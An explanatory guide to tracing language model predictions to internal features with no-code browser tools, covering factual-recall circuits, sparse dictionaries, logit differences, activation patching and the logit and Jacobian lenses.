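# Tracing language model behaviour to internal features without writing code

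## What it means to trace a behaviour to a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that aims to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers look at the numbers inside a network while it runs and change some of them to see what happens. Much of the work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Until recently, doing it required writing code. Several groups have now built browser tools that let a person type a prompt, look at what the model computed, and alter parts of that computation with a mouse.

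Many of these tools work with features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear when the text contains something a person can recognise, such as the name of a country. Tracing a behaviour to a feature means showing that the feature was active and that the output depended on it.

Most language models will continue "The capital of England is" with "London". An explanation of why they produce "London" rather than "Paris" should show where and how the word "England" made a difference. Saying that the model knows the answer leaves this out.

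### From the prompt to the next word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has its own way of splitting. In *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool of the same name, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token then becomes a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

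A stack of layers works on these lists one after another. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it is easy to study, has 12 layers, and Llama-3.1-405B has 126. The numbers that a model holds at one layer and one token position are an activation. A layer does not overwrite the activation it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. In symbols, one layer does this to the running total x:

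x_mid = x + (the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

An attention head copies information from one token position to another, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Both only add to the stream, so the final state is a sum of contributions. Tracing largely depends on this, because it lets us ask how much each contribution added towards the word "London".

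Attention lets a token position take in information only from itself and earlier positions. In "The capital of England is", the word "capital" comes before "England", so nothing the model computes at "capital" can depend on which country follows. Any trace of "London" at that position therefore reflects a general association with capitals. The position of the final word, "is", can receive information from every earlier word, and information about the country must reach it through attention.

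A step called unembedding then turns the final state into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A further calculation turns these scores into probabilities. More exactly, then, the question about London and Paris is why the logit for "London" is higher than the logit for "Paris" at the last position.

The phrase "at the last position" matters because the model makes a prediction at every position. It predicts what follows "The", what follows "The capital", and so on, but a chat window doesn't show these predictions. To produce a second word, the software adds the first to the prompt and runs the model again. The model uses only its weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) and the text so far. When Lincroft and colleagues taught a workshop for philosophy graduate students, the predictions at every position confused people so much that explaining them took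 a good part of the session. Because each run makes a new prediction, a trace explains only one token from one run. A reply of a hundred tokens involves a hundred predictions, each with its own trace.

### What happens to the country's name

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied almost exactly this prompt in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They combined 15 phrasings of the capital-city question with 15 countries and ran the resulting 225 prompts through GPT-2 small. They then decoded the residual stream at the last position after each layer, as if the model had to answer at that layer. The country's name started to show at layer 9 (counting from zero), and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

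Two attention heads carried most of the information about the country to the last position. Both attended mainly to the country's token, and the more strongly they attended to it, the more of the country's name appeared in their output there (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). An MLP in a late layer then added a component that pushed the state from "France" towards "Paris". Lv and colleagues compare this to a function, get_capital(X), where the attention heads supply the X.

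Early layers also add associated facts to the activation at the subject's position, and attention later picks one out. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) illustrates how selective attention is. When the attention output ranked the right attribute first among all tokens, that attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation. Replacing that representation with one from an early layer, before all the facts had been added, cut the rate of successful extraction by up to half.

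*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes a less orderly process, in which several mechanisms act in parallel and their effects add up. The findings come mainly from a model called Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads respond to the subject and raise the scores of related words. For Germany, these would be words like "German", "Rhine", "BMW" and "Berlin". Other heads respond to the relation, "has capital city", and raise the scores of many capitals, whatever the country. The right answer scores highest because it belongs to both groups. On this account, the words "the capital of" in the England prompt raise the scores of both "Paris" and "London", and "England" raises the score of "London" further.

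If a component raises the model's scores for "London" and "Paris" by the same amount, its effect cancels out when we compare the two. The comparison can therefore show why the model gave the English capital, but it reveals almost nothing about why the model gave a capital at all. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier research on sentences with two names in them, which explained how a model chose between the names but not how it settled on giving a name at all.

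The two accounts do not fit together perfectly, since one describes a pipeline and the other a sum, and their main experiments used different models. But one of the two heads that Lv and colleagues identified can turn countries into capitals by itself, before the late MLP acts, which looks more like several parallel contributions than a strict sequence. So it is probably a mistake to look for a single feature that makes the model answer "London", rather than several at different layers and positions.

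### Why features and not neurons

Attention heads and MLPs are large components, and each does many unrelated jobs. The obvious smaller unit to trace a behaviour to is a single neuron inside an MLP. Tracing would be easy if one neuron stood for England and another for France.

For the most part, researchers did not find neurons like that. They found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, put it, it must "smear" each concept across many of them. There is a second, more mundane difficulty: neurons are often slightly active, which makes it hard to tell when one is really responding. (Not everyone accepts that neurons are such a poor unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026),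 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons can describe a computation as sparsely as the features that researchers use in their place.)

To see how superposition could work, suppose an activation had only two numbers but the model had to keep track of three countries. It could give each country its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for England, (−0.5, 0.87) for France and (−0.5, −0.87) for Germany. The numbers are confusing when read separately, because the second is non-zero for both France and Germany. But each country still has a distinct direction, which we can recognise if we know to look for it.

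A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary model that learns such directions from data. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on a software library for this kind of analysis, define it with two equations:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is an activation from the model under study. W_enc is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, and multiplying it by h scores how well h matches each feature's pattern. Adding b_enc shifts the scores, which in effect sets a threshold for each feature. The function f then turns negative scores into zeros, and in some versions keeps only the few highest scores. The result, z, is a long list with one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. A number above zero is that feature's activation.

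The other equation converts the feature activations z back into a model activation, h′. W_dec holds one direction for each feature. Multiplying it by z adds those directions together, each in proportion to how active its feature is, and b_dec adds a constant. The result is an attempt to reconstruct the original activation from a handful of active features.

In the toy case, the rows of W_enc and the directions in W_dec would be the three country directions, with b_enc and b_dec set to zero. England's activation, (1, 0), gives scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The function f removes the negative scores, so only the England feature is active, and the rebuilt activation is (1, 0), the same as the original. If the text involves England and France at once, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the scores become 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two features are still active, but at half strength, so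 the rebuilt activation is half the size it should be. The missing half is reconstruction error. Superposition causes little error as long as few concepts are active at the same time, and real dictionaries depend on that too.

In a real dictionary, the list z is much longer than h, often 32 times as long or more. Training penalises the difference between h′ and its target, and in many designs it also penalises the total activity in z. The second penalty reduces the number of active features, which makes z easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate. Nobody supplies a list of concepts in advance, so people or another AI model name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them most.

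What h′ should match depends on the type of dictionary.

| Dictionary | What goes in | What it learns to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation at one place in the model | The same activation |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input to one layer's MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The input to one layer's MLP | A share of the output of that MLP and of every later one |

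A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder describes what an MLP did with its input. If a sparse autoencoder feature for England is active at the word "England", we learn that the information is there. A transcoder feature can represent a step in the computation, such as taking in "England" and adding something that favours "London". This is why attribution graphs, diagrams that link features to explain one prediction, usually rely on transcoders.

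None of these dictionaries perfectly reproduces what it imitates. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original model had predicted with more than 80% confidence, which made it harder. Still, features describe the model only approximately and leave out some of what it does.

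A feature's label can also be accurate but too general to explain a particular output. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that traced the prompt "The capital of France is" through OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The active features had labels such as "article usage" and "country-related information" in the early layers, then "country-related terms", and "Geographical knowledge" and "country-related phrases" in the late layers. These labels are plausible, but none mentions France or Paris, and the whole list would fit a prompt about England and London equally well. To learn why the model favours one capital over the other, somebody would have to run both prompts and look for features that differ between them.

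### Present, used, and used in general

Finding an England feature that is active at the word "England" shows only that information about England is present at that point in the model. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish what a model represents from what it uses, and the two can differ widely. Hanna and colleagues warn that many active features don't affect the output. Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that extract the sport a person plays no matter what the prompt is about, so they boost "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Conversely, a model can rely on information that never appears when a tool translates its activations into words.

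To show that the model uses the information, somebody has to change it and watch the output. The change can be a deletion, such as setting a feature's activation to zero, or a swap. In one swap that Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processes two separate prompts. The first is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the second has "Colosseum" in place of "Eiffel Tower". At layer 20, the activation at "Tower" translates into a list of words with "France" first and "Paris" third. Moving that activation onto the last piece of "Colosseum" in the second prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The information at that spot was therefore enough to produce the other answer, though it may well be stored elsewhere too.

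A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the heads that respond to the relation, performance did not drop on average, even though those heads clearly raise the scores of capitals and other suitable answers. This is because the heads do much the same thing for every subject, so the swap replaced their output with something almost identical. Swapping between two prompts can only detect what differs between them. A swap between England and France would miss the heads that favour capitals in general, though deleting their output might well affect performance.

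People are usually most interested in a further claim, that the model works this way in general. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain the problem with an example about surnames. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames causes some later feature to activate. This result doesn't establish whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether there are texts in which the Polish surname feature is active and the later one is not.

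The capital-city research shows why it helps to test a head on more than one task. On a single prompt, both of the heads that Lv and colleagues found would look like carriers of the country's name. When the researchers tried other tasks, one head was active mainly on prompts about countries. The other was active on all sorts of tasks and seemed to amplify whichever answer was already in the lead, so it would have been wrong to call it a "country head".

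Transcoders offer a possible shortcut. For two features at the same token position, Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of the earlier feature to the later one is a product:

contribution = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its direction in W_dec · the later feature's row in W_enc)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the other factor, a single number that measures how well the two patterns line up, is fixed once training is over. In principle, one could therefore read general connections straight from the weights without running any prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with their cross-layer transcoders and found the connections often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt, because many unrelated features also line up to some degree. The method did work for the addition of small numbers. For most questions, though, the evidence for a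 general claim still comes from a large and varied set of prompts.

### What "no-code" covers

In a no-code tool, the user types, clicks and drags. In PatchLens, clicking a cell shows which words an activation is closest to, and dragging the cell onto another prompt performs the swap described above. The circuit-tracer library is code, but Hanna and colleagues connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where users can generate a graph for their own prompt, click on its features and group those that seem to do the same job. ELIA also has a second AI model explain each chart in ordinary language.

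Other people have already done the work that requires heavy computing and storage. For the first Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power as it took to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, took about 110 petabytes of storage and involved training more than a trillion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). It includes both autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Someone also has to run the models. PatchLens sends its requests to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service that hosts models far too large for a personal computer.

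The user of a no-code tool cannot change which models have dictionaries, how many features each dictionary contains, or how strongly training favoured having few active features. If the dictionary for a given layer has no feature for England, the user won't find one, but its absence is not evidence that the model lacks the information. The user does choose the prompts, and has to think of useful comparisons, such as running "The capital of France is" alongside "The capital of England is".

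## Choosing a question, a model and a tool

Most questions people have about language models are too broad for these tools, because a trace explains the prediction of only one token. "How does the model know geography?" and "Why did the chatbot start writing like Shakespeare?" each cover thousands of predictions. The user has to find a point where a single next word shows the behaviour, and write a prompt that stops just before that word.

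It also helps to name another word the model could have produced, such as "Paris" instead of "London", so that anything favouring both words equally cancels out.

The model should also consistently give the word a high probability. Chat applications usually pick at random among the likely next tokens, so an odd word that appeared once may have been a fluke. Running the prompt in a tool that lists the most likely next tokens will show whether the word ranks high among them.

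### Two examples

To study how a model recalls that London is the capital of England, a user can give it the prompt "The capital of England is", which puts the answer in the next position. If the prompt is instead "What is the capital of England?", a model that has only learned to continue text may follow it with a line break or another quiz question. Some models will still continue the first prompt with "a" or "the", as in "a city of nine million people", and extra wording can rule that out. Lincroft and colleagues end their prompts about landmarks with "is in the city of", after which little except a city's name fits. A ready-made example for the graph software of Hanna and colleagues starts with "Fact:", presumably to encourage a plain statement.

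The user then needs a second prompt for comparison, and this choice largely determines what the investigation can find. "The capital of France is" changes only the country, which suits a question about how the country's name affects the answer. "The language of England is" changes only the relation, so the candidate answers become "London" and "English". This second comparison can help explain why the model gives a capital at all, which comparing countries cannot.

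The Shakespeare question takes more work, because a style is spread over a whole reply. One sign of it is "thou" where modern English has "you". A natural first attempt would be to compare "Wherefore dost" with "Why do". The model would probably produce the right pronouns, but "dost" only goes with "thou", so the trace would mostly turn up grammar. The pronoun needs to come before its verb, and the old-fashioned setting has to come from somewhere else. This pair, invented for illustration, does both:

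- From a play written in 1600: Tell me what
- From a play written in 2000: Tell me what

Only the year differs, and the candidates are "thou" and "you". If "thou" is not among the likely tokens after the first prompt, the year is too weak a cue, and the names of two playwrights might work better. If "thou" is the more likely candidate after both prompts, the year doesn't determine the choice. Revisions like these are normal. In Lincroft and colleagues' workshop, a student testing whether a model would rhyme had to rewrite the prompt because the first version led the model to a more common word that didn't rhyme.

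### The logit difference

The usual measure of such a contrast is the logit difference, which is one candidate's raw score minus the other's:

Δ = logit("London") − logit("Paris")

It has a simple relation to the probabilities:

p("London") / p("Paris") = e^Δ

In an invented example, a model gives "London" a logit of 18 and "Paris" a logit of 15 after the prompt "The capital of England is". The difference is 3, which makes "London" about 20 times as likely as "Paris". After "The capital of France is", the logits are 14 and 18.5, so the difference is −4.5. Changing the country moves the difference by 7.5.

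Now suppose the user switches off a feature in the England run, and the logit for "London" drops from 18 to 16. The difference between "London" and "Paris" falls from 3 to 1, which makes "London" only 2.7 times as likely as "Paris". "London" is still the most likely word, so a user who looked only at the top word would miss the effect.

The probability of "London" alone is a less reliable guide. All the probabilities add up to one, so "London" can lose probability because an unrelated token has gained it. The ratio between "London" and "Paris" stays the same when that happens. If a tool shows probabilities but not logits, readers can calculate the logit difference by taking the natural logarithm of this ratio. With 60% for "London" and 3% for "Paris", the ratio is 20 and the difference is again about 3.

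The user should check that each candidate word ranks near the top after the prompt that is meant to produce it, because two words can have a large logit difference even when the model is unlikely to produce either. For example, if two cities have logits of 6 and 3, their logits differ by 3, but if "the" has a logit of 18, the model will almost never produce either city.

This matters particularly for attribution graphs because, by default, the circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues explains only the most likely next tokens. It explains at most ten, or fewer if they already cover 95% of the probability, so "Paris" may be missing from the graph for the England prompt. A programmer can choose which token or direction the library explains. In the browser, a simple alternative is to make one graph for each prompt and compare them.

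### How prompts go wrong

**If the answer takes several tokens**, the tool shows only the first. If the answer is "New York", the next token is probably "New", which could just as well begin "New Delhi". One workshop participant wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. According to Lincroft and colleagues, "steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The easiest fix is to pick an example with a one-token answer. PatchLens gives every token its own row, so typing the candidate into a prompt shows whether the model splits it. You can also include the first token in the prompt and trace the next one.

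**The prompt ends in a space.** In many models, the space before a word is part of that word's token, so the expected answer is " London", with the space included. If the prompt ends in a space, that token no longer fits, and the model has to continue from a sequence that was rare in its training. The result can look like a gap in the model's knowledge. PatchLens now corrects these spaces, after they misled two people in a pilot study. In other tools, it's safest to delete them by hand.

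The prompt should break off mid-sentence, at a point where the grammar requires the word of interest. If it ends where a sentence could end, as in "London is the capital of England", the most likely next token is a full stop or a comma, and a trace of it would explain punctuation.

A comparison is harder to interpret when the two prompts differ in more than one way. Suppose we compare "The capital of England is" with "Everyone knows that the capital of France is". A feature that is active only in the second run might respond to France or to the claim about what everyone knows. The extra words also shift every later token, which makes the two runs harder to line up. Even replacing "England" with "the United Kingdom" shifts the tokens that follow. A well-matched pair can still mislead by chance, so it's worth repeating the comparison with Spain and Italy.

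**The user treats a base model as a chat model.** A base model can complete "The capital of England is", but it has not been trained to answer as an assistant, so it is poorly suited to studying why an assistant refuses a request or flatters its user. Studying those behaviours requires a chat model and text in the format used to train it, with special markers around each turn of the conversation.

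For example, a ready-made graph for the chat model Qwen3-4B, built with transcoders by Hanna and colleagues, uses a prompt that contains the question "What is your name?", the markers, a short passage of reasoning and the start of a reply, "My name is Q". The next token should therefore be the rest of the name "Qwen". The question accounts for only five of the prompt's 33 tokens.

The features available for a chat model may come from transcoders trained on its base version. For example, a demonstration in the circuit-tracer library runs the chat version of Gemma-2-2B with transcoders trained on the base version. These transcoders could lack features for anything the model learned only in chat training.

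### What the tools offer

PatchLens serves the largest models, but it only lets users read and swap whole activations. Tracing a behaviour to features requires Neuronpedia. One of its functions, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words as PatchLens does, but somebody must first fit it to each model. The table also includes two teaching tools that Lincroft and colleagues describe, Transformer Explainer and the Patchscopes Explorable, because people often come across them first.

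| Tool | What the user does | What comes back | Models | Own prompts | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchLens | Clicks and drags cells in a grid | Words closest to each activation | GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Yes | One activation at a time |
| Neuronpedia, Search and Inspect | Enters a text or opens a feature | Active features, with labels and example texts | Models with feature dictionaries, such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Yes | No |
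| Neuronpedia, Graph | Enters a prompt and groups features | An attribution graph | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma 3, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | On Gemma-2-2B; others vary |
| Neuronpedia, Steer | Picks a feature and a strength | Text written under the change | Selected models, including chat and reasoning models | Yes | Yes |
| Neuronpedia, Jacobian Lens | Enters a prompt and swaps words | Words that each layer favours | Models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, among others | Yes | Swaps |
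| Transformer Explainer | Types text and adjusts how the model picks words | A diagram of the model and its predictions | GPT-2 | Yes | None inside the model |
| Patchscopes Explorable | Browses three case studies | Results of prepared swaps | Fixed examples | No | Prepared ones only |

In November 2026 Neuronpedia's front page listed more than 40 models, but a listed model may not support every function. In 2025, the site's *Qwen3-4B* page had a button for generating a graph, while its *Gemma-2-9B-IT* page offered features to browse but no circuit tracing. Neuronpedia added gpt-oss-20b in November 2025 with most functions but left steering for later.

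Graphs are available for the fewest models, because they need transcoders for every layer and a server that can run the calculation. Johnny Lin, who created the site, launched the function with only Gemma-2-2B (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Two months later he added Qwen3-4B, at first with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt and no steering, and promised to raise the limit and add steering (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). The 33-token prompt about Qwen's name would have used just over half of that limit.

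Gemma 3 followed in January 2026, though Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*) do not specify which sizes the site can trace. In April, the site added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that also break attention down into features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The limits may have loosened since then, because new software lets the site host larger models and accept longer prompts (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*).

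The circuit-tracer library supports more models than these, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the website may not offer them. The model menu on the graph page is the best guide to which models a browser user can currently trace.

It makes sense to choose the model last, because the question determines whether the user needs features or only a rough reading of each layer, and whether a base model will do. The user should first try the actual prompt on the remaining models, since a model with 2 billion parameters may not show the behaviour at all. For a first attempt at browsing features, McDougall and colleagues recommend the demonstration for the original Gemma Scope over the one for their newer release.

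### Why closed models are out of reach

Many people would most like to ask these questions about ChatGPT or Claude, but the companies behind them keep the weights private. Outsiders can send and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, but they can't read the activations, which they would need in order to translate them into words or train a dictionary on them. They also can't change a feature while the model runs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) therefore offers its method for open-weights models. Anthropic's researchers can trace Claude because they have its weights, and Neuronpedia displays some of their graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Visitors can study those graphs but can't generate new ones for their own Claude prompts.

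A finding on an open model shows one way a language model can produce a behaviour. It is then reasonable to suspect that a closed model works the same way, but the finding is only weak evidence of this, because models differ in size, training data and later training. Results don't always carry over even between open models. Neuronpedia studied a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using a tool that describes activations in sentences, and could not reproduce the planning ahead in poetry that researchers had reported elsewhere. The small model may not plan its rhymes, or the tool may have missed the planning.

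As Lincroft and colleagues point out, a deployed assistant can also add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and retrieved documents to what a person types before the model processes it. The same question may therefore reach the model inside ChatGPT as a very different prompt.

Anyone can still test a closed model's behaviour. If the year in the play prompt determines whether an open model writes "thou" or "you", a reader can ask a commercial chatbot to continue both versions of the prompt many times and count the pronouns. If the year doesn't affect the chatbot's choice, the explanation found in the open model probably doesn't apply to it. If the year does affect it, the two models behave alike in this respect, but their internal mechanisms may differ.

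## Reading and swapping a model's internal states

Each activation in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is a list of 8,192 numbers, and the model computes one for every layer at every token position. Nobody can read these lists directly. At the end of each run, a step called unembedding converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which people can read. The simplest way to read an activation from the middle of the run is to apply unembedding to it.

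### The logit lens

Researchers call this method the logit lens. It has four steps:

1. Run the prompt and copy the activation h_ℓ at one token position after layer ℓ.
2. Apply the model's own final normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard size. The residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, so activations from different layers can differ a lot in size.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, a table of weights with one row per token. This gives every token a logit.
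4. Turn the logits into probabilities (a calculation called softmax) and list the tokens from most to least likely.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) writes this as:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

At the last layer, this is exactly how the model produces its output. At an earlier layer, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

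*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for editing facts, reads the last position of the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" layer by layer in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. No token related to South Africa reached the top ten until layer 39, where "Cape" ranked eighth, probably as the start of "Cape Town". Three layers later, "South" ranked first.

Logit lens readings from early layers often look meaningless. The model may not have computed the answer yet, but the lens can also fail when the information is already there, because it reads a middle layer as if that layer represented each concept by the same direction as the final layer. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and unembedding uses the first as the score for "Rome" and the second as the score for "Paris". If a middle layer represents Paris as (1, 0) and later layers add (−1, 1), the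 result is (0, 1). The model then answers "Paris", but the logit lens shows "Rome" at the middle layer.

This mismatch tends to be worse in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reviews research that found that the statistics of activations differ more between layers that are further apart, and that the lens favours certain tokens. The lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

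A plausible reading from an early layer can also mislead. When Benz and colleagues tried the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", "Seattle" was already among the top ten tokens at layer 3. The early "Seattle" disappeared when they reworded the prompt to end in "the iconic Space Needle of", so they suspect the model had merely associated "downtown" with "Seattle".

### A grid of readings

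PatchLens arranges logit lens readings in a grid. Each row is a token of the prompt and each column is a layer, so the cell at the bottom right holds the model's actual prediction for the next token. Each cell shows its top-ranked token, with darker shading for a higher probability. Clicking a cell lists its top ten tokens and highlights the cells above and to the left, which are the only ones that could have contributed to its activation. About 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen. For larger models, the user can hide some layers and show, for example, every fifth one.

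The design came from the workshop with philosophy students. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way to plot these readings, and several asked for something closer to the tokens. Several also wanted a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows, so Lincroft and colleagues added swapping.

They chose the plain logit lens over newer readers that need to be fitted to each model first. It works on any model the server hosts, and it applies the model's own unembedding, so there is no extra step to explain. It is less accurate, however, and users should be careful with its output, especially the left-hand columns.

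### Moving "Tower" onto "Colosseum"

The earlier swap between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum is an example of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Patching takes three runs. In the first two, PatchLens runs the source prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and shows a grid for each.

The user then drags the layer-20 cell for "Tower", which lists both "France" and "Paris", onto the same layer at "um". This is the last piece of "Colosseum" and the first position where the model has processed the whole name. In the third run, the model processes the target prompt up to layer 20, PatchLens replaces the activation at "um" with the one from "Tower", and the model continues from there. A third grid uses different colours for the cells that changed and those the patch could not affect. The final cell now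 shows "Paris" instead of "Rome".

The patch was enough to change this answer, but the model may also hold the same information elsewhere, and the patched spot may not matter for other landmarks.

The patch also doesn't show which part of the activation affected the output. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the output depended on the tokens the user read in the cell, which seems slightly too strong. The drag moves all 8,192 numbers, including whatever the lens failed to display. The activation might have carried "Paris", or it might have carried "France", with later layers supplying the city. A good follow-up would be to test a landmark in Marseille. If dragging its activation across produced "Marseille", the activation must have carried something about the city, whereas "Paris" would suggest that it carried only the country.

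### How far the answer moved

A change in the top word is a crude result. Researchers often measure a patch by how far it moves the logit difference from its value in the target run towards its value in the source run:

effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

where Δ = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the difference. An effect of 1 means the patched run favours "Paris" over "Rome" as strongly as the Eiffel Tower prompt does. A value below 0 means the patch moved the difference the wrong way, and a value above 1 means it overshot.

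As before, users can calculate Δ from probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (Colosseum) | 1% | 80% | −4.4 |
| Source (Eiffel Tower) | 85% | 0.5% | 5.1 |
| Patched | 40% | 20% | 0.7 |

The patch moved the difference by 5.1 out of a possible 9.5, so the effect is about 0.5. "Paris" overtakes "Rome" when Δ passes zero, which here takes an effect of 0.46. A patch with an effect of 0.4 would leave "Rome" on top and look like a failure, even though it had moved the difference 40% of the way. If one of the two words drops out of the top ten, the user can't calculate the effect exactly, but the word's probability is at most that of the tenth token on the list.

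To find out whether layer 20 at "um" is special, someone would have to repeat the patch everywhere else. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, and there are nine tokens from the start of "Colosseum" to "of", so this would take 720 drags for a single pair of prompts. Researchers use a program to run this sweep and plot the effect at each layer and position, then repeat it with other pairs of landmarks. PatchLens doesn't offer sweeps, and its designers turned down a request to patch several places at once because they thought it would make the tool harder to understand.

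A small sweep by hand is still worthwhile, such as patching every tenth layer at "um" and then at "of". If this model recalls cities roughly as GPT-2 small recalls capitals, patches at "um" should work in the earlier layers and patches at "of" in the later ones, because attention moves the information from "um" to "of" in the layers between.

### When a patch changes nothing

Lincroft and colleagues point out that a patch with no effect is useful to a researcher, but a beginner can't distinguish it from a bad prompt or a broken tool. One way to rule out a broken tool is to drag the cell for the last layer and last token from the source to the target. The model computes its answer entirely from the activation in that cell, so the patched run must produce the source's answer. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the set-up.

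If the check works, the usual interpretation is that the relevant information was somewhere else. But there are other possibilities:

- The two activations were identical to begin with. Both prompts start with "The", and a position can't take in later text, so a patch at "The" does nothing at any layer.
- The patch came too early. In the first few layers, the activation at "Tower" may reflect little more than the word "tower", before the model has connected it with "Eiffel".
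- The patch came too late. Once attention has copied the city to "of", changing the landmark no longer matters. At the last layer, a patch at "um" cannot affect the answer at all.
- Other positions hold copies of the same information, and the model relies on those.
- The patch moved the logit difference, but not enough to change the top word.

A single failed patch is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The evidence is stronger if patches fail across a whole block of neighbouring cells but have an effect elsewhere in the same grid.

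### The Jacobian lens

Several newer methods try to correct for the logit lens's assumption that all layers represent a concept in the same way. The tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Because of this training, when the model reaches an answer in several steps, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

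The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures how a small change at one layer affects the end of the run. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry states how much one number in the final activation changes when one number at layer ℓ changes slightly. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so the method averages it over many token positions and about a thousand ordinary texts. Multiplying an activation by the average, J_ℓ, gives an estimate of what the later layers would turn it into. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives the full formula:

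Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the earlier toy case, the later layers turned (1, 0) into (0, 1). If they always swap the two numbers, J_ℓ swaps them too, and the Jacobian lens correctly shows "Paris" at the middle layer. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged.

Another difference is that the average includes effects on later token positions as well as the current one, so the lens can show words the model is inclined to produce at some point, not just the next word.

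J_ℓ only has to be calculated once for each model. After that, each reading takes one more multiplication than the logit lens. Neuronpedia provides ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In its main example, a user asks a Qwen model how many legs there are on the animal that spins webs. The lens ranks "spiders" first, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Users can also swap one word for another inside the model, but the site's developers found it easy to overdo this on small models and had to apply the swap to fewer layers.

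The average can also be misleading. If a small change at layer ℓ raises the score of "Paris" by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero, which is wrong for every text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes the general point that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians averaged. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) interprets the readings as a rough forecast of the model's outputs, mostly over a short distance. On this view, a word on the list may be one the model is about to write, and is not necessarily a step in its reasoning.

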